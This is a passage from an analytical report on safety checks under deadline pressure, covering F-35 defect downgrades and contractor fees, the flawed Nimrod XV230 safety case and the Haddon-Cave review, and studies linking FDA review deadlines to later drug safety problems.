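The board's treatment of the F-35A's tailhook is easier to defend. The hook catches a cable to stop the aircraft if its brakes fail, and in tests it swung up and damaged the airframe. The testing sites agreed to move this flaw from Category 1 "Medium" to Category 2 "High", and the board asked for repair-cost data to separate "major" from "non-major" damage. The distinction matters because only major damage belongs in Category 1, but the board lowered the rating before it had the data. The board also downgraded a flaw that prevented pilots from checking which target coordinates a guided bomb had stored. When pilots attack targets near friendly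 troops, they must read those coordinates back to a controller on the ground to avoid hitting the troops.

### The programme office's reply and the later counts

The programme office defended the decisions in a statement to the news site Military.com (Harkins, 2018, *Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops*). A spokesman said that the board met regularly to assess categories using data and "warfighter input", that it judged them against the maturity of the current fleet, and that the warfighter approved its outcomes. Lockheed said the open items posed no imminent threat to flight safety.

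Users can have good reasons to accept a flaw. A squadron may prefer getting a new weapon this year to fixing a fault it can work around. But the attendance list does little to support the claim about users. According to POGO, the meeting included 11 people from the programme, 11 from the test force that worked with it, three from the separate operational test team, and one lieutenant colonel from the Air Force's combat command. Nobody represented Navy or Marine Corps operators, though those operators may have approved the results elsewhere.

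Later counts can partly test whether the programme was solving its worst problems. The War Zone's *F-35 Hit With Cluster Bomb Of Damning Reports* gives the late-2018 count, from documents that the trade publication Defense News obtained. POGO's *F-35 Design Flaws Mounting, New Document Shows* describes the programme document that contains the 2020 total.

| Date | Category 1 | Category 2 | Total open |
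|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 111 | 855 | 966 |
| Late 2018 | 13 | not given | not given |
| February 2020 | 9 | 874 | 883 |

In about two years the number of Category 1 flaws fell by 102, but the total fell by only 83, because Category 2 grew by 19. (The board had also downgraded 19 flaws, but the match is a coincidence.) Testers kept finding new flaws while engineers fixed old ones, so these net counts can't show how many of the original 111 the programme repaired. The February 2020 total was ten higher than the figure in the latest report from the Pentagon's test office, according to POGO's *Uncorrected Design Flaws, Cyber Vulnerabilities, and Unreliability Plague the F-35 Program*. More than 160 of the open flaws had no plan for correction.

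Downgrading certainly accounts for part of the fall in Category 1. Defense News' *Five F-35 issues have been downgraded, but they remain unsolved* (2020) found that the programme office had since lowered five of the 13 late-2018 flaws to Category 2, with stopgap fixes in place but the problems not eliminated. Together with the 19 from June 2018, that makes at least 24 flaws that left Category 1 through downgrading. A stopgap can justify a lower category if it makes the flaw less dangerous, so the programme office has a better case for these five than for flaws like the transponder, where the obvious workaround relied on a pilot remembering a switch seconds before ejecting.

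The downgrades did not keep the test on schedule either. Operational testing formally began in December 2018, almost three months after the target date.

### The Marine Corps declaration of July 2015

The Marine Corps had faced its own deadline three years earlier. It planned to declare initial operational capability, the point at which a service considers its first unit able to fight with a new weapon, between July and December 2015. The written requirement was a squadron of 10 to 16 F-35Bs, with Marines trained and equipped for missions that included attacking ground targets close to friendly troops. On 31 July, the Marine Corps declared that a squadron at Yuma, Arizona, had met the requirement. The squadron had ten aircraft, the minimum, running interim software that supported only a few types of weapon.

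Part of the case for readiness rested on a trial in May 2015, when Marines flew six F-35Bs from the assault ship USS Wasp. Nine days before the declaration, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wrote in a memo that the trial was not an operational test, formal or informal, and could not show that the aircraft was ready for combat deployment. His office judges weapons independently of the people buying them. Some combat systems were missing or not cleared for use, and the deck had almost none of the other aircraft that would normally crowd it. Even with contractors' help, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six jets flyable on a given day.

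The Marine Corps stood by its decision. When General Joseph Dunford, the commandant, announced it, he said the squadron met the requirements the services had set out for Congress and could deploy to a ship or a rough airfield. He cited seven weeks of flying at sea, several large exercises and an evaluation with live weapons.

Dunford and Gilmore could both be right, because they applied different standards. The Marines' requirement covered the number of aircraft, training and a list of missions, and the Marines decided for themselves whether they had met it. Gilmore asked whether anyone had shown that the squadron could fight in realistic conditions. A reader who took "operational" in its ordinary sense would have assumed that someone had shown this. Fortune's *The F-35 Is Still a Mess* (2016), reporting on the test office's next assessment, described aerodynamic problems and many faults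 in the aircraft's eight million lines of code. Marine F-35Bs flew their first combat strike in September 2018, more than three years after the declaration.

### The production decision that waited until 2024

The decision on full-rate production went differently. Federal law bars a programme from starting full-rate production until the test director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The F-35 report depended on simulated battles as well as real flights, because no test range could reproduce the dense air defences and large numbers of enemy aircraft the jet might face.

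The simulator was still unfinished in 2020, after the original date for the full-rate production decision had passed, and the Pentagon postponed the decision repeatedly. Pilots flew the required simulated missions in 2023, and operational testing finished that September, according to DOT&E. The test office submitted its report in early 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March, about five years later than planned.

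This gate was harder to get around than the defect categories. The programme office could lower a flaw's category at its own meeting, but the test report came from the test director, who answered to the Secretary and Congress. The simulated missions were also specific enough that everyone could see whether pilots had flown them.

Waiting also caused fairly little disruption, since Lockheed kept building aircraft. In 2018 it had funding to deliver 90 F-35s, which POGO calculated was 56% of the 160 a year planned for full-rate production. So the test requirement delayed formal approval by years but did much less to limit how many aircraft entered service before the tests ended. The requirement might not have stayed in place through such a long delay if it had stopped production.

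### Late aircraft, incentive fees and a smaller upgrade

Aircraft still arrived late after approval. GAO found in 2025 that Lockheed had delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The main cause was Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion set of new hardware and software. In July 2024, with finished jets piling up at the factory, the programme began accepting aircraft that could not yet fight, and by May 2025 it had accepted 174. The services used them for training, and the programme withheld about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed met further conditions. This got the jets out of storage, but delivery no longer necessarily meant that an F-35 was ready for combat.

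The programme also paid Lockheed a fee for on-time delivery. Under the contract for aircraft delivered from 2021 to 2024, the company could earn part of that fee for a jet up to 60 days late. The delays expected for the next production lots were so long that Lockheed stood to lose most of the fee. The programme then changed the contract and redirected more than $200 million of the unearned money to software laboratories, repairs and test equipment. It believed problems in these areas were causing the delays, but the change meant that Lockheed was paid from a fund it had failed to earn. Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it was dedicated to "delivering on our commitments".

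Lockheed's fees for keeping the fleet ready had a similar weakness. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) examined payments tied to the full mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform all its missions. Each quarter, the programme office and Lockheed adjusted the measured rate for problems outside the company's control, such as delays caused by the services. In 19 of 39 performance periods from 2020 to 2023, the adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher payment band. It earned over $55 million, compared with an estimated $30 million without the adjustments. GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments were valid under the contract, and it is fair not to penalise a company for someone else's delay. But the fees were meant to improve readiness, and the full mission capable rate fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025.

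For 2024 the programme office dropped that measure and based payment on a supply measure instead, saying that Lockheed had more control over it. It set the target at 77%, down from 82% in 2023. The actual figure in the last quarter of 2023 was 76%.

The programme has also reduced its main upgrade, Block 4. In 2018 officials planned to use Block 4 to correct many of the flaws left over from development, and they promised 66 new capabilities by 2026. The estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and the programme now plans to finish a smaller set of capabilities in 2031 at the earliest. Others will wait for future upgrades not yet defined. Officials told GAO that the new plan does not meet the original intent but should deliver improvements more predictably. That may well be better than repeating a promise the programme can't keep. In May 2025, though, officials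 could not give GAO the list of capabilities they had approved, so the programme had a new completion date before it had settled what Block 4 would include.

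## The Nimrod safety case, signed off with hazards still open

Unlike the F-35 board, which had a list of the 19 flaws it downgraded, the British officials who accepted a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 did not realise how many hazards it left unresolved. The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime patrol aircraft. One of those hazards destroyed an aircraft two years later and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the Defence Secretary appointed to investigate, set out the history in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

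### What a safety case is for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, if fuel might leak near a hot pipe, the safety case could claim that no fire will start because insulation keeps the pipe's surface cool. It would need evidence for this, such as temperature readings and inspections of the insulation on aircraft in service. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, distinguishes this argument from the safety case report, which documents it. An organisation can produce the report even if it has no sound argument.

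British industry adopted safety cases because detailed rules could not keep up with technology. Until 1974 most workplace safety rules were written for one industry at a time, after accidents, and prescribed specific remedies. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set general goals instead, and many operators began using safety cases to show they met them. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Cullen wanted operators to use the safety case to satisfy themselves that their activities were safe, and to keep discussing it with the regulator.

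New regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, to find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, which works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military aircraft take on new missions and equipment, so somebody has to examine the whole aircraft as its crews fly it. This is especially useful for an old aircraft, because decades of modifications can create dangers that none of its designers considered.

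### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was derived from the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province, Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. Soon afterwards a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning XV230 exploded at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

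Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had probably collected in a compartment, the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, and ignited on a hot-air duct. British and American air safety agencies confirmed its main conclusions. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

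Three design decisions had created the danger. The manufacturer fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, connected an additional air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, the aircraft could spill fuel close to a duct heated to around 400 degrees.

### How the safety case was made

The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod outsourced much of the safety case to BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft. BAE knew the design well, but it was also judging its predecessors' work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Review's executive summary, describes three phases of work between 2001 and 2005. BAE carried out the first two and the ministry's team the third, with the defence technology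 company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds.

BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. A BBC report on the inquest, copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, mentions a meeting that August where participants identified and categorised hazards. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that officials signed off the "so-called 'completed' safety case" during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

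BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, so between 40% and just under 70% had at least one of these labels. Many carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

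Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, was open and unclassified. In the third phase, the ministry's team had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 as "Tolerable". The danger on the aircraft remained, but H73 no longer stood out as unfinished work. In November 2004, while the safety case was still incomplete, part of the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

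The safety case also contained basic errors about the compartment where the fire probably started. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several of them.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flight |
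| Insulation reduced the temperature of the duct's surface | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Nimrods had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate in the last row applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours. If it applied to each coupling, the estimate would be closer to the record, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic. An engineer who inspected the compartment could have corrected the claim about fire suppression, and any crew member could have explained when the duct was in use.

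### Why nobody caught the errors

The people drawing up the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In Haddon-Cave's view, this assumption turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise. That record is good evidence against a fault that would destroy an aircraft every year, but much weaker evidence against a rarer one. If a fault destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, and the risk is constant, the fleet has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of going 30 years without such a loss.

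The Nimrod of 2004 also differed from the aircraft that had begun this record. The manufacturer had added the extra air conditioning and the refuelling equipment, the RAF had flown the fleet harder since the late 1990s, and its parts had aged. And the record included a serious fire on an earlier Nimrod, XW666, which its crew ditched when they could not put the fire out.

There was also pressure to finish. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners, although his executive summary does not tie the rush to a particular deadline. The ministry was short of money and repeatedly reorganising itself. The Review's chapter on these years, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, lists a 3% budget cut between 2000 and 2003. It also lists a goal for the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, to cut its output costs by 20% by 2005/06. A former senior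 officer told Haddon-Cave that people once had to be on top of airworthiness to get promoted, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

This pressure helps explain why the ministry left a relatively junior person to manage the project without adequate supervision, but it does not excuse BAE for concealing the number of open hazards. The handover would have been a much better safety check if BAE had had to state that number before anyone signed.

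QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and failed to ask useful questions. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. It had never clarified its role, and the ministry's team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully itself, so QinetiQ's approval may have given it false confidence that someone else had. On Future Combat Systems, by contrast, the independent reviewers examined the evidence and persuaded the Army to lower some of its ratings.

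Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. A careful safety case would very probably have identified the danger, since the duct, the missing fire protection and the history of leaks were all visible. To prevent the accident, the ministry would also have had to act on the finding by changing the aircraft or restricting its use. The late delivery of the Nimrod's replacement, the MRA4, also contributed, because XV230 would otherwise probably have left service before September 2006.

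### Responses to the Review

BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret for the deaths and acknowledged mistakes in what it called the 2001 safety review. It said it had already applied the lessons, which the Board of Inquiry had first identified in 2007. In another statement, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*, BAE said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". This is partly true, because nobody can prove where the fuel came from. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and the safety case contained errors regardless of the fuel's source.

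Haddon-Cave described BAE during his inquiry as "a company in denial", as quoted in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Two weeks after the Review came out, BAE's chairman Dick Olver appeared to dismiss its conclusions at a public meeting, according to CAAT's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). CAAT campaigns against the arms trade, so it is not a neutral source. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it.

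The Ministry of Defence accepted more of the blame. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again to the families and said the Review had identified areas where "we have failed in our duty". Haddon-Cave, however, rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he thought the problems lay in its structure, culture and procedures rather than in indifference.

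The Review did not have the powers of a statutory public inquiry. It worked on ministry premises with some ministry staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, saw its conclusions and its willingness to name individuals as clear evidence of independence. The naming remains controversial. On the website *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a critic argues that the failures began in the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave unfairly blamed officers who served from 1998 onwards. This dispute is about who was responsible for the wider decline in airworthiness, and it does not change the fact that BAE left hazards open in 2004.

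### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally and described the result as "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, sometimes to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Operators and maintainers had too little say. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write its safety case, and few there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

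Safety cases for older aircraft often reconstructed design documents from decades earlier and ignored wear and deterioration. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, thought it counterproductive to recreate the safety case that designers should have written at the start. They recommended identifying the hazards in the aircraft as it was now and deciding which to reduce first. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic safety case", whose writers find a fault too late to redesign the system affordably and look for reasons why it is acceptable. This is a risk for any safety case begun after an aircraft has entered service.

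Lord Cullen had heard much the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, including one from a former railway inspector who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". The Nimrod's problems were therefore not unique to one contractor or aircraft. But inquiries follow disasters, and rarely examine safety cases that led engineers to fix a fault in time. The Nimrod accident shows how safety cases can fail, but not how often they do or whether the RAF would have been safer without them.

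Haddon-Cave considered safety cases "invaluable" if people used them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them in a much slimmer form. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise "Risk Case", backed by one register of risks and kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for operators and maintainers. He chose the new name because the document was meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. He proposed defining it as "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British legal standard, an operator must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

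### The Military Aviation Authority

The government accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations, and Haddon-Cave later praised the speed and thoroughness of the ministry's response. The main institutional change was the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for military flying. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement and support organisation, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety, though this is the ministry's view of its own reforms.

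The changes to safety cases themselves were less complete. The regulator's manual still uses the term "safety case" rather than "Risk Case", and defines it much as before. It does ask for a coherent argument that covers both the aircraft's equipment and how people operate and maintain the aircraft. It also includes a chapter on the errors in the Nimrod safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a similar appendix in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors.

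The old habits also persisted, and the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with no clear argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. It commissioned a study from Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and academics. Niteworks reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review, and recommended, among other changes, that the regulator be able to endorse safety cases at key programme milestones and before an aircraft joined the military register.

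The regulator accepted the recommendations. Its endorsement adds a review from outside the programme, as QinetiQ's signature was supposed to do in 2004. The endorsement will be a better safeguard than QinetiQ's signature only if the regulator's staff read the safety argument, compare it with the aircraft and refuse to endorse it when important hazards are still open.

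## Drug-review deadlines and the safety of drugs approved just before them

Drug approvals are better evidence than accident inquiries of how often hurried safety checks do harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed hundreds of new drugs against published deadlines, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm that appears once a drug is on sale. Researchers can therefore compare drugs the agency approved just before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They have done so since 2008 and still disagree about the result.

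### The review clocks

A company must apply to the FDA before selling a new drug in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its label is appropriate and whether the manufacturing is adequate. The label is part of the safety check because it tells doctors which doses to use and which patients should not take the drug.

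From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees that the FDA could spend on more staff, and in exchange the FDA would review drugs to a deadline (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). The FDA has six months from the date a company submits its application to review a "priority" drug, one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing products. For other drugs, the limit was 12 months until 1997, when it became ten. The goal is to meet the deadline for 90% of applications.

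The FDA is supposed to approve a drug or turn it down by the deadline, which it can extend by three months if the company makes a major change to its application during the review. No law requires the agency to meet the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But if it missed too many, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. It has much less reason to hurry its review of a drug that is already late, because that drug can no longer count towards the year's goal.

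The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients could get a typical new drug more than a year earlier. The deadlines weren't the only reason, since the fees also paid for reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

### The 2008 study and its correction

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved since the Act. They checked whether each drug had later left the market for safety reasons, received a new black-box warning (the most serious warning on an American drug label) or lost one of its dosage forms, such as a particular tablet.

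About 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.3 (14/86 divided by 3/97), where 1 would mean no difference.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and perhaps unusual group. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues explained the agency's objections in a letter to the journal.

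Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data and added more recent information. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives both sets of results.

| Version | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio from these percentages |
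|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% had severe safety problems | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3.4 |

The link remained after the correction, but it was weaker and rests on few drugs. Fifteen per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline is 13 drugs, and 5% of the other 226 is about 11. If three of those 13 belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall from 3.4 to about 2. The dispute was partly over which drugs belonged in which group, so an error of that size was a real possibility. The corrected data put only 28% of drugs near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". Part of the gap may come from drugs that the FDA first rejected and then approved after the company resubmitted them, because a resubmission starts a new clock.

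### The larger study of 2012

In a follow-up study with more data, Carpenter and colleagues first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month clock, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Approval was also fairly likely in the seventh and ninth months, so approvals did not simply stop at the deadline. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 while the limit was 12 months and in month 10 after it became ten months. Drugs submitted before the Act showed no such peak.

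The paper then compared outcomes for 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It counted a drug as near the deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. The estimates adjust for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Estimate for drugs approved near the deadline | Approximate 95% interval |
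|---|---|---|
| Black-box warning | Odds ratio 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | Odds ratio 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued dosage form | Odds ratio 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The withdrawal figure of 6.92 is an example of false precision, because the data are compatible with anything from a modest increase to a thirtyfold one. For discontinued dosage forms, the data are also compatible with no difference. The results are more persuasive because all four estimates are in the same direction, and none of the paper's other checks showed a statistically significant link in the opposite direction.

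The 2012 paper suggests that rushing causes harm in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for these steps, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs were less likely to go before an outside committee after the deadlines were introduced than before. Drugs approved near a deadline also seemed less likely than others to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

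### December, month-ends and holidays

If time pressure makes reviews worse, other deadlines should have a similar effect, including those not set by law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for this effect in approvals from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. These regulators have different formal time limits, and Cohen, Gurun and Li knew of none with a quota of approvals to fill by the end of the calendar year.

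December accounted for 18.6% of all approvals, against an average of 7.4% for each other month. Its share was 15% in the United States and 21% in the other countries. Regulators also approved more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, about 45% more in the United States and about 50% more elsewhere. The American figures are more reliable because they use the FDA's own approval dates. The dates for the other countries are when a commercial database first listed a drug as registered or launched, so companies' launch schedules may have affected the pattern there.

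Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in the other countries. They also surged before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. A worldwide change in the drugs themselves could hardly explain both patterns.

The researchers then counted reports of adverse effects in the United States and the EU, where these were available. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Those approved in the last ten days of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in the EU. Some of these estimates are fairly weak. The US December figure, for example, narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level after controlling for disease and year. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the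 drugs approved that month also had more reports each. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators rush to finish pending work, and that they lean towards approval because people notice a new drug at once, while its harms may take years to appear.

Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure. Doctors fail to report many cases, a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, and drugs taken by more people attract more reports. The December difference remained in the American data when the researchers allowed for each drug's use. They roughly estimated the deaths involved from an average of 77 December approvals a year, about 1,200 reports per drug and a 20% increase. This gives about 18,500 extra reports a year, of which about 7.6%, or 1,400, would concern deaths. Other assumptions raised the total to as many as 9,000 deaths a year. These estimates assume that haste caused the whole difference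 and that the drug caused every reported death, so they are better read as an indication of the possible harm than as a count of deaths.

### Hasty reviews or hard cases

Drugs approved just before a deadline can have more safety problems even if the deadline didn't cause them. Suppose reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and spend the remaining time on drugs with ambiguous trial results. The drugs approved in the last weeks would then be riskier from the start, and would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed.

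The peak moved from month 12 to month 10, which shows that the deadline determines when the FDA approves drugs. It doesn't show that the deadline makes those drugs less safe, since reviewers might leave the hardest decisions until last. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, and by comparing drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both comparisons supported the link between deadlines and safety problems. But reviews typically took much longer before the Act, so a drug approved in 10 or 12 months then may have been an unusually easy case. Matching also accounts only for characteristics that researchers can record, such as the disease, and not for a reviewer's private doubts about a trial.

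Some later evidence fits the hard-case explanation. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, counting withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety communications. Treatments approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.1, according to Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017). The sample included only three withdrawals, so this support from a different team concerns warnings far more than drugs leaving the market. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of events of those with longer reviews, which is the opposite of what we would expect if speed alone were dangerous, and is probably in part because easy cases finish quickly.

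AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported a similar pattern in a newer analysis of 260 treatments. The time from approval to the first safety action was about a sixth as long for treatments that the FDA took more than 400 days to review. These reviews had lasted longer than the standard limit, so difficult drugs are a more likely explanation than a last-minute rush to meet the original deadline.

The December results are the best evidence for haste, because they separate time pressure from the length of the review. A difficult drug is more likely than an easy one to still be under review in its tenth month, but that month is no more likely to fall in December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators saved up long-running cases for the end of the year, and the drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked. The researchers also checked whether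 companies timed their submissions so that risky drugs would come up for decision in December. They found more reported adverse effects for drugs approved in December, but not for drugs whose deadlines fell in that month.

Haste can also do more harm when an application is difficult. A hurried final week may not affect the review of an easy application, but a difficult one may need the discussion that the FDA leaves out. In that case the deadline would cause some of the harm, but comparing all drugs approved near it with all others would overstate how much.

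FDA officials continued to dispute that the link existed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study omitted other influences on safety and contained data errors. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), an FDA team used the agency's internal database to follow 219 drugs submitted since November 1997. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new black-box warning. An approval's closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. Priority review predicted a 3.5-fold increase in black-box warnings, but Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials* that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept greater risk.

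The officials had a stake in the answer, but they had better records than outsiders of when each review began and ended. Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out even a large effect. The result for black-box warnings is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with the 2012 study. The team concluded that these safety problems "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review", so the reviewers might not have been able to avoid them. This is the agency's most detailed response to Carpenter. The FDA still aims to act on 90% of applications on time.

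*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a study by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including FDA co-authors, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after 1992. This doesn't support the idea that the Act made drugs generally more dangerous. It also doesn't contradict Carpenter, who compared drugs within the deadline system. The extra staff may have improved most reviews while the deadline harmed a few, or the deadline may only have sorted the riskier drugs into the last two months. In the corrected 2008 data, about 8% of all the drugs had severe safety problems. If 8% would also have had them without a deadline, sorting alone would explain the difference between the 15% and 5% rates.

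There is strong evidence that deadlines cause drug approvals to cluster just before them. It is more likely than not that drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems, although the FDA's own data show no difference. Two to three times as many problems is a better guess than seven times. Haste probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has separated its effect from that of difficult cases.

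Even if the deadlines were proven to increase harm, they might still be worthwhile, because patients with a fatal disease may gain more from getting a drug 14 months earlier than other patients lose from a missed warning. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that if regulators are normally too cautious, a more relaxed review in December could do good on balance, but there would be no reason to relax it only at the end of the year.

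### Safety gates without a drug regulator

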